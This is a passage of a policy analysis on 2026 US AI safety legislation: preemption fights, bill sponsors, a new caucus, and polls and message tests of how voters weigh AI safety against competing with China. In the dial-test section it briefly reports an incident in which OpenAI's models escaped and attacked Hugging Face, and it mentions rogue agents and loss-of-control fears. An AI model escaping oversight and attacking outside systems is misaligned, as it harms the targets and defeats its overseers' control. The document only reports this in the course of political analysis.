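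- The July bill overrode less, though it still displaced the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, had been worried about the June draft and now called the bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" (Capitol Releases). It had three Republican sponsors and three Democratic ones, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records.
- Trahan's revised version, out by early December, lets stronger state laws stand. Obernolte is not formally on it, although she says they are still talking.

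Safety advocates became more supportive of the proposal as its preemption shrank, and its main Republican backer, Obernolte, was missing once it no longer preempted stronger laws. Since the stated target was catastrophic risk from the start, this is the best evidence from Congress that a coalition can depend more on preemption than on how the danger is defined. It isn't conclusive, because the revised version also gives the government power to block models, which Obernolte might dislike just as much. Other provisions changed too. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July bill, criticizes it for dropping the June draft's whistleblower protections, so that employees could report a danger but "just can't keep their job afterward".

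The SAFE draft won a Republican's support without relying on preemption. Maloy praised it because it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Her argument comes from the states' rights tradition that helped defeat the proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025. Republicans who want one national rule and those who want to protect their states' powers can both support a safety bill, but probably not the same one. Maloy is only one member, though, so her support is little evidence of how her colleagues would vote.

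The choice of agency explains less about who backs a bill, since Republicans have sponsored bills that rely on the Energy Department (Hawley), Homeland Security (Moran) and Commerce (Maloy). *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) avoids the choice by having Commerce's standards institute, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defense, intelligence and health agencies jointly set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agency could still matter later, because it affects which committees handle a bill and therefore which chairs can stop it.

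After their victory in November, Democrats had less reason to trade away state laws to pass a federal bill. In July, Trahan needed Republican committee chairs and a Republican speaker to bring her bill to a vote, and many Republicans wanted preemption in return. From January, her own party will schedule the votes. In October, some Democrats had also feared that Republicans would push through a bill of their choosing before the new Congress arrived, but that danger was receding.

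The election is unlikely to be the only reason preemption disappeared from the three main bills, a change Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The summer's incidents and pressure from advocates could also explain it. The groups that wrote to Senate leaders on September 16 had already demanded a federal minimum that states could exceed. Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate and Trump's signature to make a bill law, so preemption may well return to the negotiations.

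The Thune–Klobuchar effort shows what such a trade could look like. In September, Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, along with an override of state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Democrats would have gained stronger duties than most states impose, and Republicans would have gained a single national rule. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

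### Campaign groups and a new caucus

Campaign groups use the same meanings to press legislators. The Future of Life Institute mainly uses "catastrophic" to mean loss of control. When several heads of state published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" in September, the institute's policy director responded by demanding an immediate limit on AI systems that improve themselves (Brakel 2026, *We must pressure AI companies*). The institute also runs a campaign called "Protect What's Human", a slogan that could appeal to people who fear extinction or people who fear losing their jobs.

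Leading the Future, a political fund with money from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began in 2025 by warning about lost innovation and a Chinese lead. Opponents of regulation also disrupted executive orders, sought broad preemption and ran down the clock in Congress. *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, published by the newsletter Transformer, argued in spring 2026 that these tactics had failed, citing a new bill that had passed in Illinois. Transformer's staff expect AI groups to spend far more on the 2028 election than on the midterms. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky who is leaving office, thinks money will settle the matter because Congress won't "bite the hand that feeds it".

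Two of the bills' sponsors, Don Beyer of the SAFE draft and Nathaniel Moran of the kill switch bill, are trying to build a more durable group. They are launching a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with George Whitesides, a California Democrat. Whitesides told Newsweek that doing nothing or banning AI was "a false choice", and that only controllable AI would bring the technology's full benefits. Under the caucus's name, members can join out of concern for safety or for American competitiveness.

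A caucus can't send a bill to the floor. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, wants a joint committee on AI modeled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. That committee could write legislation, and it took jurisdiction over nuclear policy away from other committees. A similar committee for AI would avoid disputes between the Energy, Homeland Security and Commerce committees over AI bills, but the chairs of existing committees would have to give up some power to create it.

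## 2019 to 2026: what polls and message tests show about voters

Researchers can't run experiments on senators, but they can question thousands of voters and vary what those voters hear. They use three kinds of study, which answer different questions:

- An opinion poll asks people whether they favor something, such as more regulation of AI. It shows how common a view is. But agreeing is free, so a poll doesn't show what people would give up to get what they want.
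- A forced trade-off question makes people choose between two things they may both want, such as safety and a lead over China. It shows which one they rank higher, provided the question describes both fairly.
- A message test exposes people to different arguments. If researchers assign the arguments at random, they can measure what the wording changed. If they ask everyone which argument is strongest, they learn only what people think would persuade them.

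### Early tests of the race argument

Researchers at GovAI, then part of Oxford University, ran the first relevant experiment in June 2018, surveying 2,000 American adults, and published the results in 2019. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, everyone read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people, chosen at random, also read one of three short news articles. In one, a senior National Security Council official argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The other two warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. One quoted Elon Musk, and the other quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

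Participants then rated how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the race worse, and that it should cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages. On average, they weakly agreed with both. The article about staying ahead changed their answers little, but everyone had already read that a race was under way, so it had little to add. The Musk article cut agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The Hawking article gave the same warning about war without the same effect, so the Musk result may have depended on who was speaking, or on chance.

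By 2024 pollsters were asking directly whether the United States should race to build powerful AI. The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that wants AI to develop more cautiously, polled 1,040 Americans in late June. According to TIME, 75 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries. People worried about national defeat could choose it for that reason alone, so the result is weak evidence of what respondents would sacrifice for safety.

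On another question in the same poll, half of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and strict testing. Only 23 percent wanted it to build such systems as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China.

An undated poll from America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, comes closest to measuring how the race argument affects opinion. At first, 66 percent of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19 percent preferred ones that allow it, with almost no difference between the parties. After the pollsters raised the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose to 33 percent, and support for limits fell to 50 percent.

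The group concluded that the threat from China "can soften support for restrictions". That seems right, but the poll had no control group, and people who hear the same question twice may guess which answer the pollster wants. Respondents also heard no rebuttal to the China argument, yet more of them still wanted limits than speed.

### When voters have to choose

Change Research, a polling firm that works mostly for Democrats and progressive groups, has twice asked voters to weigh regulation against competitiveness. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes both surveys.

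| | March 23–28, 2025 | April 3–7, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered voters | 2,299 | 2,702 |
| Cost of stricter rules in the question | American companies become less competitive globally | The United States may cede its lead in AI to China |
| All voters | Majority for stricter rules | Majority for stricter rules |
| Republicans | Majority for stricter rules | More for regulation than against |

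The firm's public summary describes these results in words, without percentages. Its wording for Republicans is weaker in 2026, which may mean that their support had fallen below half. But the question had also changed, from a general loss of competitiveness to a loss to China, so any drop may be due to the mention of China rather than a shift in Republican opinion.

Most voters in the 2025 survey also wanted to keep the American lead in AI and slow China's progress. They evidently wanted both safety and the lead, but chose safety when they had to pick one.

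Trade-off questions that leave out China produce larger majorities for safety. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, 2026, asked whether people prioritized safety or innovation. Respondents chose safety by 76 percent to 12, and Republicans chose it by 73 percent to 18. The published results don't name a sponsor. Few people will say they are against safety in the abstract, so this result is less informative than one from a question that specifies what people would have to give up for it.

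Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the results of a poll of 1,202 adults taken from September 24 to 27. In the poll, 86 percent wanted to hold AI companies to independent safety standards even if that slowed progress, and 9 percent were against this. The poll also found that 69 percent thought it important to stay ahead of China. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) points out that the poll didn't show how people ranked that goal against safety.

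**Choosing between whole proposals**

A conjoint experiment tests more elaborate trade-offs. People choose between two proposals whose features vary at random, and researchers use many such choices to estimate how much each feature adds to a proposal's support. For example, one proposal might promote innovation and let companies regulate themselves, while the other puts safety first and has governments regulate them. Because several features change at once, people find it harder to give the answer that sounds best.

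In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), two political scientists at Swedish universities, used this method in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans. Their proposals differed in whether they favored safety or innovation, put governments or companies in charge, and set national or international rules.

Proposals that put safety first won 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. In China it was too small to be statistically reliable. Americans also preferred government to company control. They had no clear preference between national and international rules, whereas people in five of the other countries favored international ones.

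Left-right ideology made no difference to these choices across the seven countries, although people who thought AI was risky or unpredictable cared more about safety. If that holds in the United States, a warning or an incident could change what voters want by changing how dangerous they think AI is, even if their politics stay the same. But the proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. They didn't mention frontier models or the possibility of another country taking the lead, so the study doesn't test the race argument.

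### What voters wanted in 2026

Several polls asked simpler questions and reported the answers by party. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center conducted one, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), before the summer's incidents. The Associated Press and the research organization NORC ran another in late September, summarized in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Navigator Research, a polling project that advises progressives on their messages, published a third, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in October.

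| Poll | When, and how many people | View | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February 17–March 20; 1,330 adult citizens | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 65% | 77% | 53% |
| AP-NORC (Labow) | September 24–28; 2,140 adults | AI is developing too quickly | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Navigator Research | Early October | Want more regulation of AI | 66% | 74% | 61% |

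Majorities of both parties held each view, but the share was 13 to 24 points higher among Democrats. Support for regulation was also common before most people could have heard of rogue agents. In Navigator's series, support for more regulation rose from 60 percent in December 2025 to 66 percent in October 2026. That is a modest rise for a period that included the attack on Hugging Face, a public resignation over extinction risk, and the heads of the leading AI companies asking to slow down.

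The share of people who thought AI was urgent changed much more. In December 2025, 7 percent put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. That share rose to 11 percent in August, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October. The incidents and warnings probably contributed, but the disputes over data centers and the midterm campaign may have too, since they were in the news at the same time.

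How many people want to slow AI down depends heavily on the question. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47 percent said companies should slow down and 30 percent said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, for a total of 77 percent. AP-NORC found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast. The two polls were taken over almost the same days, so events can't explain the gap. Quinnipiac's options included a safety reason for stopping, which may have attracted people who didn't object to the speed itself. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

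**Which catastrophe worries people**

AP-NORC's poll also asked what the government's priorities for AI should be. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Around half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. The parties agreed about control and workers, but Republicans were more likely to emphasize economic growth and competition with China.

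In Quinnipiac's poll, 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. Human misuse includes the weapons and attacks covered by the mass-casualty meaning of "catastrophic", although some respondents may have been thinking of fraud or surveillance. This preference helps explain why politicians who fear loss of control often talk about biological weapons and hackers.

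Navigator's categories are harder to interpret. When respondents picked their top two concerns, 44 percent chose safety and security, 35 percent the economy and 35 percent effects on society. But the security category combined scams and cyberattacks with dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so someone worried only about scams would have counted the same as someone who feared extinction.

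### Which warnings move people

In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI risk, tested which subjects would get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports the results. The 1,063 American participants saw 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each of 15 screens showed four messages, and participants picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them take an action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

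Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons did moderately well, mainly because Trump voters and the oldest participants liked them. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced, but they say they didn't test those explanations.

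The ranking is useful for a campaigner deciding what to put on a leaflet, but it is weaker evidence about what changes people's minds. The method only compares messages with one another, so a message can come last and still persuade people. Participants were also predicting their own behavior, and their predictions about jobs may be unreliable, since people in focus groups cared deeply about employment but rarely connected it to political action because they thought retraining was their own responsibility. The test also had no theme about losing to China, so it can't show how the national-defeat meaning would have ranked.

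An earlier experiment shows that warnings about existential risk can still have an effect. A master's student at Oxford, funded by Lightspeed Grants, randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups read an article saying that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe if someone misused it or people lost control of it. One version was frightening, one emphasized promising efforts to reduce the danger, and one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control. The policy questions came from a 2023 poll.

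The frightening article raised people's estimates of existential risk the most. The share who gave the risk the highest rating rose from 2 percent to 9 percent. The frightening article also increased support for a six-month pause the most. But all three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, with no statistically significant difference between them. People who expected regulation to work were more likely to support it, and the hopeful article encouraged that expectation.

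If those results hold up, a politician who wants a pause has reason to frighten people, while one who wants an ordinary regulator can do about as well with a calmer message. The evidence is preliminary because the articles differed in more than emotional tone and the student tested many outcomes without firm predictions.

**A real incident and a skeptical audience**

Engagious, a research firm, used focus groups with dial tests to study how conservatives and liberals reacted to warnings about AI. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show whether they like what they hear. The firm held separate sessions for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on July 28 and 29, 2026, and again on August 13 and 20. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) doesn't name a client or give the number of participants.

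The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August sessions, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's models had escaped and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious says what had seemed like conjecture in July "became reality" in August.

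This suggests that people who distrust a messenger can still be persuaded by an event. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. That distrust would also explain why those leaders' warnings had left many Republicans unmoved.

But the sessions can't show how much the incident itself mattered. The groups were small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done badly, with the argument that AI is dehumanizing. It also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes, or news coverage between the two rounds, could have made the August script more persuasive. A proper test would randomly assign people to scripts that differed only in the account of the incident.

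Related research makes the firm's interpretation more plausible. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a test in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read stories about harm from AI. Every story increased their concern, but stories about an identifiable victim increased it more than those that relied on statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The Hugging Face incident had no identifiable human victim, but it was a specific, real event.

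Participants in the July sessions supported six proposed measures, including Energy Department tests, incident reporting, a "kill switch" and stronger chip export controls, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Conservatives were more receptive to these specific measures than to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men objected that American rules would not bind China, but most of them supported a binding international agreement. Sponsors of such bills may therefore be able to win conservative voters' support for testing AI without convincing them that it could end humanity.

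### Why broad support need not produce votes

Many voters think AI could be disastrous but vote on other issues. The clearest evidence comes from The Argument magazine's survey of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of the electorate expected extinction and still ranked other issues higher. They may doubt that politicians can do anything about it, or they may have answered the extinction question without much thought.

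Other polls also rank AI low among voters' concerns. In January 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, surveyed 8,559 people and found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although it had gained more importance than any other issue over the previous year. In September, AI came last of 13 issues in a poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new organization led by Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of those voters also said AI was moving too fast. Even after AI rose in Navigator's poll, 61 percent of people put inflation and the cost of living among their five priorities, almost three times the share that chose AI.

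A legislator who votes against a popular AI bill therefore risks little if voters are choosing candidates based on prices. Industry donors and party leaders care much more about the bill and will remember the vote. Trippenbach and colleagues make a similar argument, citing public policy research that finds elites and institutions mostly decide the outcome when the public pays little attention to an issue. They warn that concern about jobs or children might raise the pressure on Congress but could end in narrow measures such as age limits for chatbots.

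Neither party clearly loses by doing nothing, either. In mid-September 2026, a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge on AI (Rothschild 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage. AP-NORC found that 23 percent trusted Democrats more, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Because the polls disagree on which party is ahead, party strategists can't be confident that a safety bill would win them votes.

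Republican legislators have a further reason not to break with the president. In the poll of likely voters that found Republicans choosing safety over innovation by 73 percent to 18, only 18 percent of Republicans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, while 40 percent approved and 42 percent weren't sure. Most Republican voters wanted safety but didn't blame him for its absence. Some may have thought he was providing it, since 28 percent said safety was his priority.

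General support for regulation also doesn't show which bill voters want Congress to pass. When Navigator asked people to choose the three groups they most trusted to regulate AI, 48 percent chose independent experts and 33 percent chose a new federal agency. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI (MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026)). Several bills in Congress fit these preferences but differ on licensing and on overriding state laws. Annenberg found that 52 percent wanted the federal government, rather than the states, to take the lead. That majority is too narrow to settle the dispute over preemption, and people can want federal leadership without wanting to cancel state laws.

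One poll suggests that AI could still affect how people vote. In September, 71 percent told Quinnipiac that they preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails (Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026)). But the question was only about AI, whereas a real candidate also has a party and positions on taxes, abortion and immigration. Bores, one of the country's best-known supporters of AI safety laws, lost a 2026 race for Congress in New York after becoming a leading target of the AI industry's political spending.
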